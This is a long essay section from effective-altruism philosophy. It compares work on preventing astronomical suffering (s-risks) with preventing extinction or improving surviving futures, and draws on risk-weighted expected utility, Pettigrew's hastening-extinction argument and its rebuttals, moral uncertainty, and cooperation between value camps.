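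During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, participants debated whether extra work should go towards making our extinction less likely or towards making the futures in which we survive more valuable. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and then settled space, that would count as survival. One participant thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1 per cent likely this century. Another, in the *Discussion Thread*, concluded that the danger from AI is almost entirely to the value of the futures in which we survive.

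The forum's round-up of the week, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image. Whatever the split, we can't infer from the vote how forum users would rank s-risk work, because making surviving futures more valuable includes both preventing astronomical suffering and perfecting a good society. The distinction matters a great deal in the model. If the hopeful forecast put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent instead of 10 and nothing else changed, about three times as much would be at stake in bad futures as in extinction, but 33 times as much would still be at stake in middling futures as in bad ones.

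Participants repeatedly asked what anyone can do to improve the future. David Manheim asked whether this work is tractable at all in the title of a post listed on the debate's EA Forum page. In *jackva's Quick takes*, the forum user jackva thought the whole exercise might be counterproductive, partly because few projects fall predictably on one side of the line.

The same complaint applies to choosing between preventing s-risks and making better futures likelier. The areas MacAskill considers promising include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and improving decisions about the rights of digital beings. Success in any of these could also prevent astronomical suffering. A classical utilitarian has to choose between the two aims mainly when considering narrower work, such as surrogate goals or research on which experiences are best.

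### If the value of good futures levels off

Some of the views described earlier put an upper limit on value. On those views, a small utopia is close to the best possible future, so improving middling futures gains less. If every middling future is worth 0.8, they have only about five times as much at stake as bad ones on either forecast. If the worst future is also far worse than the best is good, bad futures have more at stake than middling ones.

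A limit on value can also make suffering inside good futures much more important. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe views that total the good and the bad separately and limit each total. On such a view, a common-sense utopia around one star might get more than halfway to the limit on good, and misery around one star might get equally far towards the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled all 10²² reachable stars, with misery around one of them, would then achieve less than half of the possible value. Someone who held this view would have a strong reason to prevent an s-risk even if it affected only a tiny part of a flourishing galaxy.

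A hedonistic classical utilitarian can't use this reply, because she thinks a second happy galaxy is worth as much as the first. She might accept a limit on the value of the universe as a whole, but that would hardly change her priorities if there are vast numbers of alien civilisations. Anything humanity does would then make only a small difference to the total, so each unit of happiness it added would count for almost as much as the one before.

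Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one way returns could diminish for her. If she cared most about the chance of creating infinite value, she would try the most promising methods first, and further resources would add less. But an ordinary happy civilisation would still fall far short, because it would not try any of those methods.

### If people agree more about what is terrible

Almost everyone thinks severe suffering is bad, but people's ideals differ widely. S-risk researchers may therefore find allies more easily than people promoting a particular kind of utopia.

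This reply suits a hedonist surprisingly well, because her ideal is unusual. The best future on her view might consist of simple minds in constant bliss, which many people would regard as a waste of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even two classical utilitarians would agree on a plan, because the two would still have to decide which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best. At present, people with different ideals can all support better health and less poverty, but advanced technology would let each group pursue exactly what it wanted, and their plans would diverge.

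A shared aversion to pain could be a starting point for agreement, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it isn't enough, since many people value some unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise and sad films. These examples show that people won't agree on a complete theory of value, but people could still agree not to torture digital minds for a thousand years.

Trade could help the hedonist get some of what she wants without persuading anyone. In one of the essays' examples, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other accessible galaxy, so both get nearly everything they hoped for. This works only if the majority has little use for the other galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that many people will want them, perhaps to extend their own lives or build monuments to themselves. They roughly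 guess that if one person in a thousand has suitable altruistic values, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those whose demand for resources never levels off.

Suppose, then, that classical utilitarians could hope to gain 1 per cent of the accessible universe in each middling future, and that they used it ideally. That gain would be worth about 0.004 on the hopeful forecast and 0.008 on the mediocre one. Bad futures would have about three times as much at stake on the hopeful forecast and more than twice as much on the mediocre one. If disagreement limits the upside this severely, s-risk work can be the better choice even for someone who places no limit on value. On the hopeful forecast, the ranking would reverse only if she thought she could hope to gain more than about 3 per cent.

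Wide agreement also means, as noted earlier, that other people will probably do some of the work anyway.

### If utopia needs many conditions and dystopia needs few

Gloor mentions the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If utopia is fragile and dystopia takes many forms, the average future in space will be worse, which could shift even an upside-focused view towards preventing bad outcomes.

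Like the earlier arguments about complex values, this argument is most convincing for people who value other things besides happiness. For a hedonist, good is not more fragile than bad, because happiness alone is enough to make a future good. Vast good and bad futures both require enormous numbers of efficiently run minds, and differ only in whether those minds are very happy or very miserable. Gloor's astronomical suffering scenario, where most of the population suffers at medium intensity, might be far less bad than the best future is good.

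Even if a good future is simple, it could still be harder to reach. People might have to avoid war, keep control of AI, work out which minds can feel, and then persuade those in power to care. In that case, the model's measure of progress may be misleading, because the factors of 33 and 44 assume that a year's work removes the same share of the missing value as it would of the risk of a bad future. If many conditions must all hold, making one of them 1 per cent more likely than before makes the good future only 1 per cent more likely.

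On the mediocre forecast, a relative increase of 1 per cent in the chance of a vast good future, from 5 to 5.05 per cent, gains 0.00045. A relative cut of 1 per cent in the risk of a bad future gains 0.00019. Pursuing the upside therefore does about 2.4 times as much good as s-risk work, down from 44 times. If the chance of a vast good future is instead 2.4 per cent, Gloor's figure for near-paradise, the two kinds of work do almost equal good. If it were 0.1 per cent, s-risk work would do about 20 times as much good as pursuing the upside. On the hopeful forecast, pursuing the upside still does 33 times as much good as s-risk work, because good futures are already about as likely as middling ones.

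Pessimism about the average future doesn't always favour work on the best futures. The review that criticised the model of multiplied factors also suggested that, with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, so improving it could be astronomically more important than survival. But perfecting one factor would, on average, only double that value, whereas averting a vast bad future would still gain about as much as a near-best future is worth.

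MacAskill's own approach may avoid this problem. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state from which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, rather than perfect each condition separately. If ten conditions are independent and each has an even chance, all ten will hold only about one time in a thousand. If they instead all depend on whether careful and well-meaning people are making the decisions, and that has an even chance, all ten will hold about half the time. Making such leadership 1.5 percentage points more likely would then gain as much as eliminating every bad future on the hopeful forecast.

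## Risk aversion, moral uncertainty and cooperation as further reasons

The classical utilitarian in these comparisons multiplies the value of each future by its probability, ignores who bears the risks and who benefits, is certain of her ethical view, and acts only on her own values. Changing any one of these can make bad futures count for more in her decisions, even if she still believes that a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering.

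### Caution about bad outcomes

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the second, because multiplying values by probabilities gives it 50. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to take the certain 49.

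Diminishing pleasure can't explain that choice, because the hundredth species pleases Sheila as much as the first. Pettigrew concludes that a theory of value doesn't settle how to act. Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes, but someone who doesn't know which outcome her action will produce also needs a rule for choosing between gambles. That rule might allow for caution.

He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, which replaces each outcome's probability with a weight that also depends on where the outcome ranks. The weights come from a risk function r, which rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is r(the chance of doing at least that well) minus r(the chance of doing better). If r(p) = p, the weights equal the probabilities and the rule agrees with expected utility. If r(p) = p², worse outcomes get more weight and better ones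 get less. For Sheila, an even chance of 100 species would then be worth only 25.

The table applies r(p) = p² to three futures with invented probabilities.

| | Vast bad future | Extinction | Vast good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of doing at least this well | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk-adjusted weight | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 | 0.25 |

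The expected value is 0.4, but the risk-weighted value is 0.06. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to extinction raises the risk-weighted value by 0.91² − 0.9² = 0.0181. Moving one point from extinction to the good future raises it by 0.51² − 0.5² = 0.0101. Under expected utility theory, each change is worth 0.01.

Risk aversion gives the bad future extra weight because it is the worst possible outcome, not because it contains suffering. The bad future is still as bad as the good one is good. If someone saw no chance of a future worse than extinction, risk aversion would give extra weight to extinction instead.

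In the four-future model, this much caution strengthens the case for s-risk work but doesn't always make it the top priority. Under the hopeful forecast, removing 1 per cent of the risk of extinction does about twice as much good as removing 1 per cent of the risk of a bad future, down from 3.6 times. The two do equal good when r(p) is about p^2.9. Someone that cautious would give up a 50 per cent chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 14.

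Risk aversion makes more difference on the mediocre forecast, because vast good futures are rare there and so lose most of their weight. With r(p) = p², turning 1 per cent of middling futures into good ones does only 2.3 times as much good as removing 1 per cent of the risk of bad futures, compared with 44 times without risk aversion. If the exponent is above about 2.3, s-risk work does more good. On the hopeful forecast, improving middling futures still does 18 times as much good as s-risk work with r(p) = p².

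### The argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew shows that caution can also have a much more alarming result. In his model, he assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to a billion years of extraordinarily happy human life, worth 10¹⁹ units, and one in ten million to an equally long but miserable future, worth −10¹⁹. Extinction within a century has a probability of one in a hundred, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre or shorter future worth 10¹¹.

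A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, while the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount by working towards a painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Measured by expected utility, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of very happy life.

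With r(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice. The miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the happy one about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much even though it is a hundred times less likely. Pettigrew considers this level of risk aversion only moderate. With it, Sheila would be roughly indifferent between 35 species for certain and an even chance of 100.

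The same thing happens on the mediocre forecast. With r(p) = p², humanity's certain survival is worth about −0.037 instead of 0.03, so preventing extinction does harm. Survival is worse than extinction for any exponent above about 1.24. On the hopeful forecast, survival is still worth 0.23 with r(p) = p².

Pettigrew finds that his result doesn't depend on the initial probability of extinction, but it can depend on what counts as good. If art, knowledge and other goods made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. At 1.6, even making that future eight times as valuable wouldn't be enough. The result is also less secure if both charities spend some of their money on improving surviving futures.

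He doesn't recommend acting on the argument. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a sign of a problem with the utilitarian assumptions behind it, but he remains agnostic. He hopes the paper won't change where anyone gives money, and that people will think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a long miserable future should work against that future directly, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism or ending factory farming. For any reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to shift the probability to middling and happy futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. In the three-future example, moving a point from the bad future to the good one gains 0.0282, compared with 0.0181 for moving it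 to extinction. For a risk-averse classical utilitarian, this turns Pettigrew's argument into a case for s-risk work, if she can find work that shifts the probability this way.

Trying to cause extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children. The realistic alternatives include war, extreme climate change and uncontrolled AI, and many people might survive these in worse conditions. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether extinction sooner would be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they deny that those are our options.

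They also show that caution about risk differs from concern about suffering. Suppose ours is one of two inhabited planets. There is a 30 per cent chance that both will become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance that both will become utopias, worth +100 each. A dead planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², neither planet's gamble is worth taking. Humanity can go extinct now and leave the other planet to face its gamble, or it can wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation there too, and then go extinct.

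Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30 to 15 per cent, but it also halves the chance of a utopia. The theory values going extinct now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, so it recommends going extinct now. Someone who counted a dystopia three times as heavily would value going extinct now at −20 and waiting at −10, and so would prefer to wait. A risk-averse utilitarian and a suffering-focused one can therefore disagree about what to do even when both fear the same future.

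Pettigrew has a second argument, for people who aren't risk averse themselves. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight, all roped together, who must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He argues that since many future people will probably be cautious, everyone should be cautious on their behalf.

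Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They imagine Ann and Bob, who are cautious in a way that Buchak's theory allows. One policy gives Ann a certain small benefit and Bob a 1 per cent chance of a large one. The other gives Ann a 98 per cent chance of the small benefit and a 1 per cent chance of the large one, and gives Bob a 2 per cent chance of the small one. Ann and Bob may both prefer the first policy. But each pattern of benefits can be equally likely under either policy, with only the recipients differing, so an impartial policy-maker should be indifferent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best response is to deny that people's preferences about risk show what is in their interest.

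Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who they will be. Suppose you could have a child now who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk but would certainly have a satisfactory life. If you adopt the attitude to risk of the child you will have, you should have chosen the other option whichever you choose.

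Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a more natural reason for the climber to turn back, which is that she shouldn't expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. Such a duty could also support caution about the far future, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

### Duties to the people who might suffer

Knutsson argues from the ethics of risk that exposing someone to a risk of extreme harm needs a justification, and that larger benefits to other people are not enough by themselves. The risk is harder to justify if the person hasn't consented, if someone else makes the decision, and if someone else stands to benefit. He finds it especially troubling to impose such a risk for a "pure" benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

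He gives the example of driving fast. If an injured person needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, it seems right to hurry to the hospital even though this slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. But it would be wrong to put pedestrians at risk of severe injury just to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson thinks that filling space with happy beings would be more like the second drive. A good future and a terrible one would differ so much that they would almost certainly contain different people. A patient who accepts a risky operation hopes to recover, but the victims of a terrible future couldn't have consented to the risk and would gain nothing from the good future that might have happened instead.

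Someone can accept this argument and still count happiness and suffering equally. She would believe that she has duties that limit how she may pursue a vast good future. A strict classical utilitarian recognises no such duties, except as rules that usually lead to good results. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, though he says his argument is not just an application of that doubt.

Besides providing a pure benefit, preventing extinction saves people alive today from dying. Knutsson discusses those deaths separately, as personal disasters. He objects mainly to the further aim of creating happy lives in the far future, where classical utilitarians think most of the value lies.

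It is also unclear who imposes the risk. A scientist who develops a vaccine against an engineered pandemic doesn't torture anyone, even if the descendants of those she saves build a cruel civilisation. Knutsson notes that failing to act may not always count as imposing a risk. A couple who decide not to have a child don't obviously endanger the people that child might have protected. If failing to act matters less, the duty is weaker for outsiders who merely fail to prevent an s-risk. It applies most clearly to people whose projects could cause one, such as developers of powerful AI. A donor could satisfy it by not funding dangerous projects, without giving anything to s-risk research.

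Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Preventing wars and improving political institutions may qualify. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a great deal. On the hopeful forecast, shifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival adds half a point to the probability of vast good futures and a hundredth of a point to that of vast bad ones. The rule would forbid a project that did this unless it also reduced the risk of bad futures in some other way, even though a classical utilitarian would value the added good at fifty times the added harm.

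Lukas Gloor suggests a milder duty by comparing people who want a vast happy future to prospective parents. Parents who want many children have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that none of the children ends up predictably unhappy. Gloor thinks people who want to create many happy beings similarly have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions against accidentally causing an s-risk. He bases this duty on fairness and responsibility towards others rather than on which outcome is best.

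The comparison captures something that a simple total leaves out. If a couple refused a cheap test that would have spared one of their five children a painful disease, the happiness of the other four wouldn't excuse them. But the comparison doesn't imply that people should have children only if they can guarantee that every child will be happy. It also limits how much parents must sacrifice, since they need to take only reasonable precautions. Similarly, someone planning to settle space might have to pay for good safeguards and accept some delay, but she wouldn't have to make s-risks her first priority.

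DiGiovanni mentions a similar position, that we have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for beings who get nothing good in return. One can hold this position without deciding how much various lives or populations are worth.

### Uncertainty about the weight of suffering

A person may also find symmetric views the most convincing without being certain of them. Suppose her credence, or degree of belief, is 90 per cent in classical utilitarianism and 10 per cent in a view that counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness. If she averages the two weights for suffering in proportion to her credences, she gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. She should then act much like someone with an N-ratio of 10.9, even though she thinks the correct figure is by far most likely to be 1.

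On the hopeful forecast, preventing bad futures ranks equally with preventing extinction at an N-ratio of about 4.5, which she would reach with a credence of about 3.6 per cent in the suffering-focused view. For preventing bad futures to rank equally with improving middling ones, she would need a credence of 46 to 48 per cent, depending on the forecast. An average weight of 10.9 is also well below the very rough threshold of 100 that Gloor proposed for a downside focus.

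The average depends on treating a unit of happiness as equally valuable on both views and letting the weight of suffering vary. She could instead treat a unit of suffering as equally bad on both, so that happiness counts 1 on the symmetric view and 0.01 on the other. The average weight of happiness is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and suffering counts only about 1.1 times as much as happiness. With the same credences, she would now prioritize preventing extinction over preventing bad futures on the hopeful forecast.

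The choice is hard to settle because each view specifies only how much happiness and suffering matter relative to each other. This leaves open whether the suffering-focused view gives more weight to suffering than classical utilitarianism does, or less weight to happiness. Someone could argue that torture seems equally terrible on both views and that the views differ on the value of creating pleasure, or that they agree about pleasure and differ on how bad torture is. Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons have correct answers.

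Variance voting avoids comparing the views' units directly. It rescales each view's ratings of the available options so that every view's ratings have the same spread around their average, and then weights each view by its credence. The table shows the value each view assigns, on the hopeful forecast, to three projects that would each remove 1 per cent of a problem. The figures are in hundred-thousandths of the value of a vast good future.

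| Project | Symmetric view | View that counts suffering 100 times | Average, weighted 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 49 | −50 | 39 |
| Preventing bad futures | 13.5 | 905 | 103 |
| Improving middling futures | 441 | 441 | 441 |

If the only options are preventing extinction and preventing bad futures, the simple average favours preventing bad futures by 103 to 39, but variance voting favours preventing extinction. Variance voting gives each view's values the same spread. With only two options, this makes the gap between them count equally on both views, so the view with the higher credence wins even though the choice matters far more on the other view.

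Adding the third project, improving middling futures, puts that project first and moves preventing bad futures above preventing extinction. The symmetric view rates the new project so highly that rescaling leaves almost no difference between its ratings of the other two. The ranking of s-risk work therefore depends on which alternatives are listed, even if nobody intends to choose some of them.

Another proposal is to imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain over what to do. With 10 per cent of the seats, suffering-focused delegates would lose a straight vote on which problem should come first, but they might secure about $1 million of a $10 million fund for s-risks. They might get more by trading, for instance by agreeing not to oppose extinction prevention if the other delegates funded safeguards against near misses.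 A parliament would probably give s-risks a share of the money, whereas a donor who averaged the weights would spend the next dollar on whichever project scored highest.

Averaging also gives extreme views great influence. The strongest suffering-focused views give some suffering absolute priority. If that priority amounts to an infinite weight, any credence above zero in such a view makes the average infinite, and the person should act as though she were sure of the view. Variance voting and the parliament can limit this because they don't give a view more influence just because it implies higher stakes.

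She must also consider views that favour survival more strongly than classical utilitarianism does. Pettigrew discusses the views that intelligent beings are valuable whatever their lives are like, and that we owe it to past generations to continue what they began. If she gave a tenth of her credence to a view that counted happiness 100 times as much as suffering, and another tenth to the reverse, the average weights would be equal again. Moral uncertainty favours s-risk work only if she gives more weight overall to views that prioritize suffering than to views that prioritize happiness or survival.

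People agree more about what is terrible than about what is good, so reducing s-risks may, as DiGiovanni points out, count as an improvement on more views than creating any particular kind of happy civilisation. But this agreement doesn't show how large the improvement is. Uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, because of the option value discussed earlier.

### Cooperation with people who disagree

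Someone who is completely certain of a symmetric view still has to deal with people who aren't. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) notes that effective altruists who want a flourishing future have sometimes clashed with those who want to prevent the worst futures, especially over the value of reducing extinction risk. He thinks both groups should focus more on goals they share.

He suggests several. Both groups should want future decision-makers to be impartial and to care about all sentient beings, including animals and perhaps digital minds. Both have reason to prevent great-power wars, which make extinction and s-risks more likely. Both want people to think carefully before deploying powerful technologies or settling space, rather than leaving these decisions to economic competition. They can also agree on keeping malevolent people out of power and preventing a permanent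 dictatorship.

A classical utilitarian can support all of these for her own reasons. The list shows which projects other people will also welcome, but not that they do more good than her other options. Baumann himself says it isn't clear how tractable political reform is. The most effective project by her standards might be one that suffering-focused people don't value, such as a bunker that would let humanity recover from a pandemic. Baumann doesn't consider such work uncooperative, because many ethical views support preventing extinction.

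Gloor thinks people who care about the long-term future should treat their combined work as a portfolio that reflects the variety of their ethical views. Each person would consider what the group needs and what she does unusually well, as well as her own ethical priorities. An alignment researcher might spend some of her time on preventing near misses, even if she would otherwise have spent all of it on making alignment succeed.

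Both sides could gain by trading work. Suppose Alice, a classical utilitarian, can do either 2 units of work on preventing extinction or 3 on s-risks in a year. Bob, who gives priority to preventing suffering, can do either 3 on extinction or 1 on s-risks. If each works on their own priority, they achieve 2 units on extinction and 1 on s-risks. If they swap, they achieve 3 on each. Alice then spends the whole year on s-risks while still weighing happiness and suffering equally, and more extinction work gets done than if she had done it herself. The exchange depends on trust, since either could gain by promising to swap and then working on their own priority. Bob must also be willing to help prevent extinction, which he may think is harmful.

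Gloor gives reasons to cooperate even without a formal exchange. Some people value helping others achieve their goals when it takes little effort, or avoiding great harm to what others care about when this doesn't require too great a sacrifice. Others expect to benefit in return. Some also cooperate because of theories of decision-making on which their choice is evidence about, or linked to, the choices of similar people elsewhere, perhaps in other parts of a multiverse. Gloor urges everyone not to sabotage work based on other values. Suffering-focused people already offer something valuable if they don't obstruct efforts to help humanity survive.

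How much this should change a classical utilitarian's plans depends on how much she would have to give up. Accepting a safeguard that slightly delayed a good future would be a small concession, but helping to prevent space settlement would be a very large one, for the reasons given earlier. Gloor thinks s-risks deserve significant attention from people who care about the long-term future, but doesn't propose a particular share. A portfolio that reflected everyone's views would include s-risk work without ranking it above everything else, and its share would partly depend on how many people wanted it and what they could offer in exchange.

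The reason for someone's extra concern about s-risks also affects what could make them give it up. A risk-averse utilitarian would lose her reason if she became convinced that rational people must maximise expected value. Someone with a duty to potential victims might need only to show that her own projects don't endanger them, and someone who is unsure about ethics might become more confident that happiness and suffering count equally. Unlike these three, Alice doesn't give bad outcomes extra weight. She is acting on Bob's values as part of a bargain, and could go back to working on extinction if Bob changed his mind about suffering or stopped keeping his side.
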